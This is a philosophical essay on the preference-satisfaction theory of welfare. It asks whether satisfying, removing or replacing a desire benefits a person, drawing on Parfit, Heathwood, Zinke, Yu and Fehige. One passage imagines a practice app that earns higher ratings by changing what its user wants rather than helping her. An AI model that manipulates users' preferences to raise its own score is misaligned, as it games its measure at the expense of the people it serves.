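# Preference manipulation and the preference-satisfaction theory of welfare

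## The preference-satisfaction theory of welfare

The preference-satisfaction theory of welfare, which philosophers also call the desire theory, holds that a person's life goes well for them to the extent that they get what they want. "Welfare" and "well-being" both mean how well a life goes for the person living it, which is separate from how admirable or how useful to others the life is. Railton (2003), in *Facts and values*, places welfare under non-moral goodness, the kind of value at issue when people disagree about what someone's good consists in. Ancient and medieval writers mostly raised the theory to reject it. According to Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, it took root only in the twentieth century, perhaps most deeply among economists, and is now one of the leading accounts of welfare.

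### What the theory claims

If a person S desires a state of affairs p and p is the case, that is good for S. If S desires p and p is not the case, that is bad for S. How good or bad it is depends on how strongly S desires p. The desire is called satisfied in the first case and frustrated in the second. Here "good" and "bad" mean good and bad in themselves, apart from any further effects.

Suppose that Ruth, who took up the violin at forty, wants to play it well. She also wants a new bicycle, though much less. A theory that merely counted satisfied desires would rank a life in which she plays well and has no bicycle level with a life in which she has the bicycle and plays badly, since each contains one satisfied desire and one frustrated one. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, reject such counting for this reason, and point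 out that taking the percentage of satisfied desires does no better. Strength has to enter. In the version that Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, describes, each satisfied desire gets a positive number and each frustrated desire a negative one, larger or smaller with the intensity of the desire, and welfare is the total:

W = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + sₙvₙ

Here s is the strength of a desire, and v is +1 if the desire is satisfied and −1 if it is frustrated. If Ruth's desire to play well has strength 8 and her desire for the bicycle strength 2, playing well without the bicycle gives 8 − 2 = 6, and the bicycle without the playing gives 2 − 8 = −6. The choice of unit makes no difference to the ranking. (Parfit himself preferred "global" versions, which count only desires about one's life as a whole or a large part of it.)

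A desire is for one thing, while a preference ranks one thing above another. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, thought this difference important because a list of someone's desires doesn't show which has priority when they conflict. When no such comparison matters, the two words can refer to the same attitude.

### Satisfaction is not a feeling

In the theory, a desire is satisfied when the world matches what the desire is about. "Satisfaction" here does not mean contentment, as it does in a customer survey. Ruth wants to play well. If she plays badly but her family praises every performance, she may be perfectly content even though her desire is frustrated. If she plays well but is too anxious to believe it, her desire is satisfied but she gets no pleasure from it.

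Defenders of the theory usually count this as a merit. Parfit imagines someone who strongly wants not to be deceived and falsely believes that nobody is deceiving him. If welfare depends only on his state of mind, nothing has gone wrong, but if it depends on whether he gets what he wants about his own life, he is worse off even if he never finds out. *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being* (Mariqueo-Russell, 2023) describes an exile who wants his children to live good lives but can learn nothing about them. Whether his desire is satisfied depends on how they fare, even though how they fare has no effect on his beliefs or feelings.

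Heathwood has defended a narrower version of the theory, which counts only satisfactions that the person is aware of. One drawback is that a spouse's undiscovered affair then does no harm to someone strongly averse to it, provided that it affects nothing else they care about. It is also unclear whether this version is still a desire theory. Mariqueo-Russell classifies views on which the perception of getting what one wants is enough as mental-state theories of welfare.

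### The rival theories

Hedonism, the best-known theory of that sort, identifies welfare with the balance of pleasure over pain. A hedonist has to say that flattered Ruth does as well as accomplished Ruth if the two enjoy themselves equally. Harsanyi objected that people want actual money, love and respect, and would not settle for an illusion of them that they could not tell from the real thing. Objective-list theories hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not people want them. Parfit's illustrative list includes knowledge, the development of one's abilities and the awareness of true beauty as good, and being deceived or manipulated as bad. An objective-list theorist can therefore say directly that Ruth's playing is good for her and that manipulating her is bad for her. A desire theorist may agree with both verdicts but has to reverse the explanation, holding that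 deception is bad for Ruth if, and because, she does not want to be deceived. If she came not to mind, the theorist would have to explain the harm in some other way.

One of the main disputes is over which explanation is right. The philosopher Tim Scanlon held that people desire things like friendship because they understand that they are good. Harsanyi replied that friendship would have no intrinsic value for solitary creatures with no wish for company, even if they fully understood how useful an ally can be. This reply is effective against the idea that friendship is good for every possible being, but less effective against the view that it is good for human beings, including the few who do not want it.

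### Why people find the theory attractive

The theory is attractive partly because a person's own preferences determine what is good for them. If Ruth cares about the violin and not about chess, then on this theory playing the violin well matters to her welfare and winning at chess does not, even if other people think chess is the nobler pursuit.

This deference rests on a view about what makes something good *for someone*. Suppose Ruth had been born with no ear for music and no interest in it, and her parents had made her practise until she played beautifully, to her lifelong indifference. It is hard to believe that playing would in itself have benefited her. In the essay already mentioned, Railton says that whatever is intrinsically valuable for a person must have some connection with what that person would find compelling or attractive, at least if rational and aware. Denying this, he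 says, would mean accepting an "intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" (quoted in Heathwood 2019, *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*). Philosophers call this condition internalism about well-being, or the resonance requirement. Wanting something is the plainest way of finding it attractive, so the condition leads naturally towards a desire theory. Heathwood adds that the theory can explain why knowledge and friendship look like objective goods, since nearly everyone wants them.

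The condition is weaker than the theory because it requires only some connection between a person's good and what engages them. Mariqueo-Russell allows that pleasure or happiness might meet it too. The condition also places no limits on how the person came to be engaged. If Ruth's parents had found a way to make their unmusical child love music, she would have found the violin as compelling as someone who came to love it unprompted does. So the best-known argument for the theory rules out goods that don't engage a person, but it allows goods that someone has trained the person to want.

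### Welfare economics and preference utilitarianism

Economists came to the theory by trying to measure welfare. A. C. Pigou, one of the first welfare economists, still believed that welfare consists of states of consciousness. Heathwood recounts that Pigou wanted to measure these states in money, and saw that he could do so only through people's desires and aversions. Later economists kept the desires and dropped the states of consciousness. According to Harsanyi, modern economics explains behaviour by people's preferences, and a "utility function" is only a convenient mathematical representation of them. Economists were glad to be rid of an outdated psychology of pleasure. They also liked being able to observe choices publicly. Only Ruth can observe her happiness, through introspection, but anyone can see that she spends her savings on lessons and not on a holiday.

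The economist and moral philosopher John Harsanyi turned this practice into a principle he called preference autonomy. In deciding what is good or bad for an individual, he wrote, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". The political theorist de Vita, in *Individual preferences and social justice*, finds the principle disturbing but calls it immensely influential in welfare economics. Harsanyi based a form of preference utilitarianism on it, holding that morality should promote the satisfaction of everyone's preferences, taken together. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1982), he presents this theory as an updated classical utilitarianism that supplies a rule for choosing between moral codes. But he excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the social total, and he distinguished the preferences people manifest from their true ones.

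In an essay printed directly after Harsanyi's, the economist James Mirrlees illustrated the method with a model that shows how the principle works in practice. Each person has a utility function that depends on after-tax income and hours worked, and decides how much to work by maximising it. An economist then looks for the system of taxes and subsidies that yields the greatest total utility. Taxes in this model change what people do and what they have, but not their utility functions. That simplification is tolerable for a tax schedule, but the model cannot represent a policy whose main effect is on what people want.

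Adding up utilities across people is difficult because each person's preferences form a separate ranking, and there is no obvious way to compare a step on Ruth's ranking with a step on her neighbour's. Greaves and Lederman examine a remedy derived from Harsanyi, which uses preferences about being one person rather than another, and conclude that it does not work well. Because the difficulty concerns comparisons between people, it does not affect the question of whether Ruth, taken alone, is better off.

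### Choices that a version of the theory must make

The simple theory counts every desire a person actually has, and most of its defenders depart from it somewhere. One choice is between actual and informed desires. Say that Ruth wants to study with a famous teacher, unaware that his method damages his pupils' hands. Harsanyi would set this desire aside as mistaken and ask what she would prefer if she had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Heathwood thinks this correction is unnecessary. He would say that getting the teacher she wants is good for her in itself but bad for her all things considered, because damaged hands will frustrate many of her later desires. He also repeats James Griffin's warning that giving people what their better-informed selves would want may not benefit them, as when someone is given caviar without having acquired the taste for it.

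If Ruth loses interest in the violin at sixty, a theorist also has to decide whether her twenty years of wanting still count. Harsanyi counts only a person's present preferences, whereas on the broadest theory Parfit considers, what is best for someone is what best satisfies all their desires throughout their life.

A final question is whether all desires count or only some. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting him to be cured. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit's knowing. Parfit finds it implausible that this makes his own life go better, so he rejects the version of the theory that counts every desire. A narrower version, which he calls the Success Theory, counts only desires about one's own life. That restriction also has awkward results, since a devoted supporter surely gains something when the team wins,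 though the desire is not about the supporter. Most theorists also exclude desires for things wanted only as means. If Ruth wants the music shop to stay open late only so that she can buy strings, and then has to cancel the trip, she gains nothing from its staying open.

### Two senses of "desire"

All these versions presuppose an account of what it is to want something, and Heathwood argues that "want" covers two different states. In the behavioural sense, to want something is to be disposed to act so as to get it. Anyone who does something voluntarily wanted to do it in this sense, and the strength of the desire is determined by what the person would choose it over. In the other sense, to want something is to be genuinely attracted to it, finding it appealing and viewing the prospect with some enthusiasm, and the strength of the desire is the degree of attraction.

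In ordinary life, people can want something in the behavioural sense without being genuinely attracted to it. Heathwood takes a case from Justin Gosling in which a man longs for a walk in the country, gets a note from a depressed friend, and goes with a sinking heart to cheer him up. Because he chose the visit freely, he wanted it more in the behavioural sense, though it didn't appeal to him at all. Similarly, a smoker who resists his cravings for a month does what he most wants in the behavioural sense at every moment, yet he would describe the month as miserable. Heathwood concludes that only genuine attraction matters to welfare. One objection is that a being with goals but no enthusiasms could still do well or badly. Heathwood answers that such a being would win its games as a chess computer does, without minding whether it lost, and would get nothing out of winning.

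Economists generally work with the behavioural sense because they can observe it in people's choices. Heathwood remarks that ease of measurement is not evidence that a theory of welfare is true. The difference between the two senses matters for anyone who infers desires from behaviour. One version of Ruth might love the violin, while another practises grimly because she promised her dying father that she would. Both may book the same lessons and turn down the same invitations. On Heathwood's view, playing well benefits only the first, but a record of their choices would not show which Ruth that is.

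But the distinction does not separate a person's own desires from desires that someone else has planted. Heathwood counts both autonomous and non-autonomous desires. In his survey of the theory, he lists but does not answer the objection that subliminal advertising might brainwash people into wanting a silly gadget. If the gadget comes to genuinely appeal to them, their desire for it still counts under the restriction to genuine attraction.

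### The questions that follow

Suppose Ruth plays an instrument badly and minds about it. Her teacher could train her until she plays well, talk her out of minding, or bring her to want something easier, such as strumming a few chords on a ukulele. Each course closes the gap between what Ruth wants and what she has, but are satisfying her desire and altering it equally good for her, and on which versions of the theory? It is also unclear when the teacher would be manipulating her, since good teachers change what their pupils want all the time and few people object. The teacher might also be an optimiser, a system that selects actions because they score highly on some measure. For example, a practice app might pick whatever exercises lead Ruth to give it five stars. Her ratings could rise because the app helps her pursue the ambition she came with, or because it has left her with one that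 is easier to satisfy. A further question is whether anyone could tell these two apps apart.

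## Satisfying a desire, removing it and replacing it

Ruth frets about how badly she plays. Her teacher could end the fretting by training her until she plays well or by persuading her not to mind playing badly. The training would give her what she wanted, while the persuasion would only stop her wanting it. One famous theory of desire has trouble accounting for this difference, even though it seems obvious.

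### Restlessness and the punch

Bertrand Russell, in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), thought that a desire was closer to a push from behind than to what people ordinarily take it to be, an attitude towards something imagined that draws them on. A hungry animal feels discomfort and moves about restlessly until it has eaten, after which it may sleep. Russell called such a series of movements a behaviour-cycle. Its "purpose" is the result that ends it, normally with a period of quiet, and the animal "desires" that result for as long as the cycle lasts, whether or not it thinks of food. He believed that human desire is fundamentally the same, although people also form beliefs about what will quiet them and are often wrong. For example, a jilted man who is too proud to admit that he wants revenge may decide that he wants to travel round the world, but find the East disappointing until he hears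 that somebody has jilted the woman in turn.

The theory explains such mistakes well. But if the object of a desire is by definition whatever stops the restlessness, the restlessness can never stop for the wrong reason. Ludwig Wittgenstein's example is a man who wants to eat an apple and loses his appetite when someone punches him in the stomach. Baumann, in *Ludwig’s Punch and Bertie’s Comeback*, quotes the absurd conclusion: "it was this punch that I originally wanted". According to Engelmann, in *Wittgenstein’s Critique of Russell’s New Theory of Judgment in Philosophical Remarks*, Wittgenstein developed his criticism of Russell's ideas from this period in his manuscripts of 1929 and 1930 and in the *Philosophical Remarks*. Griffin (2015), in *Russell’s Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, points out that Russell had earlier used essentially the same argument against William James's theory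 of knowledge. Griffin looks for a reason Russell might have thought his own theory exempt and finds none that works.

Russell's definition excludes cycles that an accident interrupts, and a punch looks like an accident. Baumann answers that one cannot tell which events are accidents without already knowing where one cycle ends and another begins, which is what the definition was supposed to settle. A more promising requirement is that the cycle end in pleasure or relief that the person's own behaviour brought about. This rules out the punch, and also a happiness drug that a stranger slips into someone's coffee. Baumann adds that the case would be different if the person had deliberately pulled unhappy faces until a companion supplied the drug. By that standard, if Ruth sulked about her playing until her teacher dosed her tea, the drug would be what she had wanted all along, when in fact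 she wanted to play the violin well.

Wittgenstein's own view was that a desire is logically connected to what would satisfy it. Saying what Ruth wants also says what would count as her getting it, even if it never happens or would disappoint her. In the *Blue Book* he remarks that someone can wish for an apple and have the tension relieved by a pear, although the wish has not come true. The apple can also arrive without relieving the tension. Baumann therefore distinguishes between a desire ending, the person feeling relief, and the desired thing being the case. Desire theorists mean the last of these by "satisfaction". Someone who talks Ruth out of minding has ended her desire and perhaps relieved her, but has not satisfied the desire.

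### Desires about one's own mind, and desires that lapse

Some desires are about the person's own state of mind, and ending that state may satisfy them. If the man in Wittgenstein's example wanted only to stop feeling hungry, the punch gave him what he wanted. Baumann describes a hungry woman who wants a sandwich partly to end her desire to eat. A reluctant addict may have a higher-order preference, a preference about his own preferences, to be rid of his craving. A treatment that removes the craving satisfies this preference without satisfying the craving. So removing one desire can satisfy another, depending on what each desire was for. Ruth might be sick of minding how she plays. If so, a teacher who stops her minding gives her something she wants, though not what she came to him for.

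Other desires are what philosophers call conditional on their own persistence. Heathwood imagines someone who wants for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday but is strongly averse to it by the time the day arrives. Presumably he only ever wanted to jump if he still wanted to when the day came, so once he loses the desire, there is nothing left to satisfy or frustrate. People's wishes about the treatment of their remains are different, because nobody expects to be alive to hold those wishes when the time comes.

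The condition may also be narrower than it looks. Ruth might want to play well at sixty provided she has not drifted away from music by then. That does not mean she is content for a hypnotist to remove the ambition. Removing a conditional desire leaves nothing unmet only if the desire ends in a way that the condition covers.

### Three levers

When Ruth plays badly and minds, a helper can respond in three ways. He can change the fact by training her. He can change her belief about the fact by telling her that she plays beautifully and getting her family to applaud. Or he can change her desire to play well. Russell noticed how tempting the second option is. People would like everyone to admire them, and they can get much of the satisfaction of universal admiration just by believing they have it, although he thought some of the original discomfort would remain.

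In the simple theory, falsely convincing Ruth that she plays well does not satisfy her desire to play well, and it may harm her if she also wants not to be deceived. But some desire theorists require a person to be aware of getting what they want. *Hidden Desires* (Yu 2022) distinguishes two ways of adding this requirement. In the first, the belief replaces the fact, so believing that they are getting what they want is good for a person and believing that they are not is bad for them, whether or not the belief is true. A businessman who wants the people around him to love and respect him, and falsely believes that they do, is a counterexample to this version. The people deceiving him have given him everything that the theory counts as good, yet his life is not going well.

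The other way is to require both fact and belief, so that a desire benefits someone only if it is satisfied and they believe it is, and harms them only if it is frustrated and they believe it is. On this version the deceived businessman gets no benefit, which Yu counts in its favour, but he suffers no harm either. The people who deceive him have still improved his score, because he would have been badly off if he had known that nobody loved him. The table applies all three versions to Ruth's desire to play well, which has strength 8.

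| What happens to Ruth | Fact alone counts (simple theory) | Belief alone counts | Fact and belief both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| She plays badly and knows it | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| She learns to play well and knows it | +8 | +8 | +8 |
| She plays badly but comes to believe that she plays well | −8 | +8 | 0 |
| She comes to want, just as strongly, only to manage the easy tunes she already knows she can play | +8 | +8 | +8 |

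Yu has a further case against both awareness versions. Two businessmen want love and respect. One gets them and the other does not, but neither has any belief about whether he does. It seems clear that the man who gets them has the better life, but because neither has a belief on the matter, the two men score the same on both versions. Yu concludes that desire theorists should drop the awareness requirement. Dropping it would keep the theory from counting people as better off because they are deceived about whether they have what they want. It would not change the bottom row of the table, where all three versions agree.

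### Why the distinction does not save the simple theory

Under the formula for adding up satisfied and frustrated desires, Ruth's frustrated ambition contributes −8 to her welfare. Removing the ambition without replacing it raises the contribution to 0, and satisfying it raises the contribution to +8. Replacing it with an equally strong desire for something that is already the case also results in +8. If the new desire has a strength of 10, replacement results in +10 and is, by this formula, the best of these options for her.

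Wittgenstein's argument explains why removing a desire scores no higher than 0 on its own. It doesn't help against replacement, because the new desire is satisfied in the full sense. If Ruth now wants to play easy tunes and does play them, she gets what she wants, and calling this satisfaction doesn't confuse it with relief from a desire.

In practice the options will differ in other ways, often to the advantage of replacement. Learning the violin takes years, during which the ambition stays unsatisfied, and the lessons may fail. Heathwood reports that desire theorists disagree about whether the duration of a desire affects the value of satisfying it. If it does, replacing a desire quickly may be better for the person than satisfying the original one slowly, even when the two desires are equally strong.

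In 1982, the political philosopher John Rawls criticized this reckoning for the kind of person it assumes. If satisfaction is all that matters, he wrote, people must be ready to take up any new convictions and aims, and "even to abandon attachments and loyalties", whenever that promises more satisfaction overall. Most people do not treat their deepest attachments this way. A father deciding how to spend his life takes his love for his children as given and asks what else would fit around it, rather than considering whether to trade it for a hobby that would satisfy him more.

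But replacing a desire is sometimes a good substitute for satisfying it. Yu describes a small child who wants chocolate ice cream but could come to want vanilla just as much and get that instead. If she has no other wishes in the matter, she seems to lose nothing. Yu also describes a man who badly wants to be taller. Since nothing will make him grow, he would be much better off if he could want to be the height he already is.

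### Changing the world or changing the preference

In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke starts from cases of this kind. She discusses preference utilitarianism, on which an action is morally good if and only if it maximises the overall satisfaction of preferences. She uses the simple theory's account of satisfaction, so one can produce it by changing the world to fit the preference, changing the preference to fit the world, or both. She grants that this contrast is a little loose, because preferences are part of the world. By "the world" she means the facts the preference is about.

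Utilitarians usually assume that we should satisfy preferences by changing the world. If Ann would rather have the apple than the banana, they would give her the apple. If Ben is starving, they would give him food and not try to make him want to die. Zinke uses the name "radical world-directed utilitarianism" for the view that only this sort of satisfaction counts. She dismisses the opposite extreme, on which only changes of preference count, as a nonstarter, since it is surely good to satisfy an existing preference when doing so frustrates no other. She defends a view between them, liberal preference utilitarianism, on which both methods are allowed and all that matters is which produces more satisfaction.

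Two cases support it. In the first, Ann is a teenager who longs to be the next big pop star but has a terrible voice that no teaching will fix. Her parents cannot satisfy this desire, but they can interest her in painting or sport, or perhaps introduce her to punk, and Zinke thinks they should. In the second, Ann is an adult planning her honeymoon with Ben. She wants to go to the mountains and he wants to go to the sea. They can afford only one trip, and above all they want to take it together. No trip can satisfy both of them, so a friend they ask for advice should try to persuade one of them to want the other's destination.

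Zinke adds that her cases work just as well if only informed preferences, which she calls ideal, count. Ann might know perfectly well how bad her voice is and still long to be a star. Zinke also argues that her opponents owe a reason for holding that satisfying people's preferences is good only if they already have those preferences. That view is more complicated than the immediately appealing idea that it is good for people's preferences to be satisfied.

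The cases are persuasive, but they don't fully support liberal preference utilitarianism. Ann's hopeless ambition is making her life worse, and her parents would make it better by helping her lose the ambition, even if liking painting did nothing for her except help her forget about pop music. On the ledger, this supports moving her from −8 to 0, but it doesn't show that moving her from 0 to +8 would benefit her in the same way as becoming a star. The means also matter. Taking Ann to an art class is ordinary and leaves her free to be bored by it. If her parents instead put a drug in her breakfast that turned her into a contented painter, the total would be the same, but far fewer people would approve. And the honeymoon couple have asked for help, knowing that one of them must give way.

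### The preference adjustment machine

If all that counts is total satisfaction, we can easily increase it by removing a person's unsatisfied preferences and giving them the strongest possible preferences for whatever is already the case. If there is an even number of fish in the Amazon, for example, we could make Ann want that as strongly as possible. Zinke imagines a preference adjustment machine that does this to anyone who plugs in. Once everybody is connected, they all want the world to be exactly as it is. Liberal preference utilitarianism implies that people are morally obliged to plug in themselves and everyone else.

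Zinke finds this hard to believe, and says that readers who do not mind it do not need the rest of her paper. So the objection rests on an intuition. She says the intuition does not fade if the machine can only change the content of preferences people already have, so the machine does not seem absurd merely because it gives people new desires. This restricted machine would do to everyone what the teacher does to Ruth when he replaces her ambition with an equally strong liking for easy tunes. Counting only desires that involve genuine attraction, as Heathwood would, does not avoid the objection either, because a machine that can make Ann want an even number of fish could presumably make her thrilled about them.

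### Preferences about preferences

A natural defence is that people do not want anyone to do this to them. Ann wants to be a pop star, and she also wants nobody to tamper with that ambition. Zinke herself strongly prefers that no neuroscientist change her preference not to commit suicide today. If changing a preference frustrates a strong higher-order preference, the machine might not maximise satisfaction.

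Her answer is to start with the highest preference and work down. Before altering Ann's ambition, the manipulator alters her preference that nobody change it, and if a still higher preference protects that one, they begin there. If the hierarchy has no top, they change all the relevant preferences at once. By the time they change the ambition, Ann has no preference left that the change would violate.

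Whether this works depends on whether a desire still counts once the person no longer has it. Ann wished that nobody would ever change her ambition, and someone has since changed it. If her wish applied only as long as she had it, it lapsed when the machine deleted it. But a wish for protection against tampering is especially unlikely to carry that condition, since its purpose is to hold against people who would like to remove it. Like a wish about one's remains, it is meant to apply even after the person no longer has it. Zinke's answer therefore also has to assume that a desire counts only while the person has it, an assumption that not all desire theorists accept.

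Yu's argument depends heavily on the opposite assumption. Yu argues that thought experiments about changing someone's ambitions leave out hidden desires that the person would very probably have. People generally want to keep the desires that make them who they are, as a lifelong supporter of a baseball team wants to keep supporting it. They would also rather not have their minds changed artificially. Someone might worry if they learned that a drug had caused their love of classical music, but not if they had come to love it through friends. People also want meaningful lives, in which they succeed at what they have worked for.

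Suppose a person has an ambition of strength 5 and a hidden desire of strength 3 to keep it. Achieving the ambition gives 5 + 3 = 8. Taking a pill that replaces it with an equally strong desire, already satisfied, gives 5 − 3 = 2. An opponent can strengthen the pill so that it also creates a counter-desire of strength 3 to have got rid of the old ambition. The total is then 5 − 3 + 3 = 5, which is still worse than achieving the ambition. The options tie at 8 only if the counter-desire has strength 6, and Yu is prepared to accept that result. But these sums include the −3 because Yu still counts the hidden desire as frustrated. If the pill works in Zinke's order and deletes the hidden desire first, the −3 becomes 0. A counter-desire of strength 3 is then enough for a tie, and one of strength 4 makes taking the pill better.

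Under either way of counting, a strong enough new desire can outweigh higher-order preferences against replacing the old one, and whoever designs the new desires also decides how strong they are. People who have no such preferences get no protection. Yu accepts this, and says that a person with no hidden desires on either side should be neutral between achieving an ambition and replacing it. This is easy to accept about ice cream, but small children and unreflective adults may lack higher-order preferences about much more important matters.

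In a footnote, Zinke raises a difficulty for her own procedure. Someone might prefer that nobody interfere with this very preference, or with any of their preferences, this one included. Such a self-referential preference has no place in a hierarchy, so there is no higher preference to change first, and one cannot alter it without violating it. Zinke isn't sure that such preferences make sense, but there is some reason to think they do, since Baumann describes ordinary desires that refer partly to themselves, such as wanting to eat so as to stop wanting to eat. The difficulty may also be larger than a footnote suggests, because most people have a general wish that nobody meddle with their minds, which naturally covers the wish itself, rather than a series of separate preferences, each about protecting the one below.

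Zinke replies that the harm of violating one such preference may be outweighed by the satisfaction of all the others. This is right as a point about totals. Suppose that Ruth has a general wish against meddling, with strength 10, alongside her frustrated ambition of strength 8. Leaving her alone gives 10 − 8 = 2. Replacing the ambition with an equally strong satisfied desire gives 8 − 10 = −2, so the teacher should leave her alone. But the full machine can keep adding satisfied desires about fish and dinosaurs until the total passes 2, and it could outweigh a wish of any finite strength in the same way. Ruth may mean her wish as a refusal, but in a theory that adds up satisfactions it is only one more quantity in the total, and no preference can act as a veto.

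### Putting existing preferences first

Zinke concludes that liberal preference utilitarianism needs a rule about when to change the world and when to change the preference. As an example, she offers a Preference Principle, which requires satisfying people's actual preferences first, provided these are ideal and are for things wanted for their own sake, and allows changing them only where satisfying them is impossible. This principle permits the parents to steer Ann away from pop music and forbids the machine, at least where people's existing preferences can be satisfied.

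The principle depends heavily on what counts as impossible. Most real ambitions fall between the voice that no teacher could mend and the apple within reach. Someone could satisfy them with enough effort or money, but a helper unwilling to provide it may be quick to call them impossible. The principle also seems to imply, uncomfortably, that if there is no food for the starving Ben, those around him should make him want to die. People who sit with the dying sometimes try to reconcile them to death, and few would call that wrong. Whether it is right in Ben's case presumably depends on how they do it and whether he would welcome it, but the principle includes neither condition.

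Zinke herself doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify the principle. Possible justifications are that people are entitled to autonomy, that their preferences make them who they are, or that they ought to shape their own desires. A preference utilitarian recognises only one moral good, the greatest total of satisfied preferences, and has no natural place for any of these. She fears that most variants of the principle face the same difficulty, including those that favour deliberate changes of preference over unconscious ones, or changes that the person endorses on reflection.

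Someone who holds the preference-satisfaction theory of welfare does not have to be a utilitarian, and could forbid the machine on moral grounds, as a violation of people's autonomy. Yu similarly suggests that a person may have reasons of self-respect to stand by an ambition even when replacing it would leave them equally well off. But the theorist would still have to say that the people in the machine are doing superbly, and that anyone who refuses to connect others is keeping them from the best lives they could have. Anyone who finds that as hard to believe as the obligation to plug in will have to look for the fault in the theory of welfare itself. The obvious place to look is the assumption that a person gains anything when someone gives them a new desire that the world already satisfies.

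## Whether creating a desire and then satisfying it benefits anyone

*A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (Fehige 1998) describes a case in which some people paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red, and then give a woman called Kate a pill that makes her wish that this tree were red. Fehige asks whether they have "really done her a favour". The simple desire theory implies that they have, because Kate has one more desire than before and the world satisfies it. Her welfare rises by the strength of that desire. Her case is simpler than Ruth's because the pill does not replace any of her ambitions. If the pill does her no good, the reason can't be that she lost something she cared about.

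### Parfit's addictive drug

Parfit used a more elaborate case against summative versions of the theory, which add up the satisfaction of all a person's desires. He tells someone who accepts such a version that he is about to make their life go better by injecting them with an addictive drug. From then on, they will wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, but it would become very painful if not satisfied within an hour. Parfit provides ample supplies of the drug, so the person can always satisfy the desire at once. The injections and their after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and the person spends the rest of each day as before.

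This person would rather not become an addict and will always regret having become one. But Parfit supposes these attitudes are fairly weak, since there is little to object to apart from the thought of being addicted and the nuisance of carrying supplies. Suppose the wish to be free of the addiction has strength 3 and each morning's desire has strength 9. Even if we subtract the wish every day, each day adds 9 − 3 = 6, and a year adds 2,190. A summative version of the theory therefore implies that the injection greatly benefits the person, whereas Parfit thinks it does them no good at all.

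Parfit rejects revising the preference-satisfaction theory to ignore any desire that the person would prefer not to have, because the revised theory would imply that agony cannot be bad for anyone. He thinks that an experience is painful because the person having it does not want it. Someone in agony has an intense desire not to be in that state, but would also prefer not to have this desire, since without it they would not be in pain. The revised theory would therefore ignore the desire not to be in agony.

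### Local and global preferences

Parfit's own solution is to count only global preferences, which are about a person's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. The desire for this morning's injection is local, while the preference not to be an addict is global. Counting only global preferences gives the answer Parfit wants, because the person is against the addiction both before and after it begins. The morning cravings don't count because the person already considered them when forming a view of the addiction as a whole.

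Parfit has another argument for global versions. He imagines a choice between fifty years of great happiness, achievement and love, and an indefinitely long life that is barely worth living, with a few small pleasures a day. Living on keeps creating small desires and satisfying them, so on a summative version the long life must eventually be better. Parfit finds this unbelievable and expects that he would globally prefer the fifty years. Heathwood replies in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* that a life twice as long as the fifty-year life and about 95 per cent as good at each moment seems better, and one twice as long again and only slightly less good seems better still. Enough such steps lead to the long, drab life. If each step is an improvement, that life is better than the fifty years, and a person with consistent global preferences would come to prefer it.

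Heathwood also finds the word "global" unclear. As a young man, Parfit hoped to become a philosopher. Few desires are bigger than that, but it was not about his whole life. Each injection is also a part of the addict's life, and the addict can consider it as a whole, so it is hard to say why the desire for an injection is merely local.

Suppose, though, that the line between local and global preferences is clear enough. Parfit's drug creates cravings without changing the person's opinion of addiction, but another drug could also create a heartfelt preference for being an addict. To judge that case, we need a rule for when people's preferences about their lives depend on which life they get. Parfit discusses this with a choice between going to a party and staying at home to read *King Lear*. He is glad he stayed at home, but he would have been glad of the party if he had gone. He concludes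 that the theory must count the preferences he would have had in each alternative as well as those he actually has. If he is very glad of the reading but would have been only mildly glad of the party, then reading gives him the better evening. By the same rule, the second drug benefits people if it makes them gladder to be addicted than they would have been to stay free of addiction.

Heathwood describes a drug that changes desires of roughly this size. In his example, a billionaire offers you a "Brand-New Life" in a city that doesn't appeal to you, with friends you have no wish to meet and a career that doesn't interest you. You can never go back. But a "complacency pill" will gradually make you want all these things once you have them, and your longing for your old life will fade. Your old life was decent but left some desires unfulfilled, and the new one would satisfy far more of the desires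 you would then have. Heathwood believes you would be better off accepting, although he would refuse the offer himself and does not think refusing is irrational.

For most people, the desires closest to global preferences are about where to live, whom to live among and what work to do. A global version that counts these desires cannot exclude the ones that came from a pill. On such a version, manipulation can therefore benefit someone if it is thorough enough. A teacher could not help Ruth by giving her a passing taste for easy tunes, but he could help her by making her want, deeply and on the whole, a life of strumming the ukulele.

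### Coffee, apples and the missing pleasure

Heathwood thinks summative theorists can accept what their theory implies about Parfit's drug, because he doubts that the case can be as described. The addict strongly wants the injection, knows when it is happening and still wants it while it happens, yet supposedly gets no pleasure from it. This is hard to imagine, and it seems impossible on Parfit's own account of pleasure, which says that a pleasant experience is one the person wants while having it.

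If the injections are pleasant, however, Heathwood points out that "addiction" is the wrong word, since psychologists define addiction by the distress or harm it brings, and this drug brings neither. The drug is more like a harmless food or drink, such as apples or morning coffee, that a friend introduces you to and you come to crave each day. The addict still wishes not to be one. Heathwood compares this wish to an aversion that a severe religious upbringing has given someone to an innocent pleasure they regularly enjoy. It would be best to lose the aversion, but if that is impossible, the person is better off enjoying the pleasure and putting up with a weaker discontent.

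This is a good reply to Parfit, but it is less effective against Fehige. If Kate never finds out what colour the tree is, the pill brings her no pleasure, yet the simple theory still counts her as better off. A theory that requires awareness would not, but it would still have to account for the case in which Kate sees a photograph of the tree and is delighted. A hedonist would attribute any benefit to her delight, not to the satisfied desire. The coffee example has the same weakness. It shows that acquiring a taste can be good for someone, but not that satisfying the desire is good apart from the enjoyment.

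### Barry's slogan

Anyone who thinks Kate gained nothing might say that satisfying a desire benefits a person only if they already have that desire. The political theorist Brian Barry suggested something like this in 1989, in answer to Rawls's complaint that a desire theorist must be ready to trade away attachments for more satisfaction. According to *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires* (Dietz, 2023), Barry granted that the complaint would be fair if the aim were for people to have as many satisfied desires as possible. But he thought it more plausible that the good consists in satisfying the wants a person actually has. He adapted a slogan from population ethics, where some philosophers favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Barry's desire theorists are "in favor of making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires".

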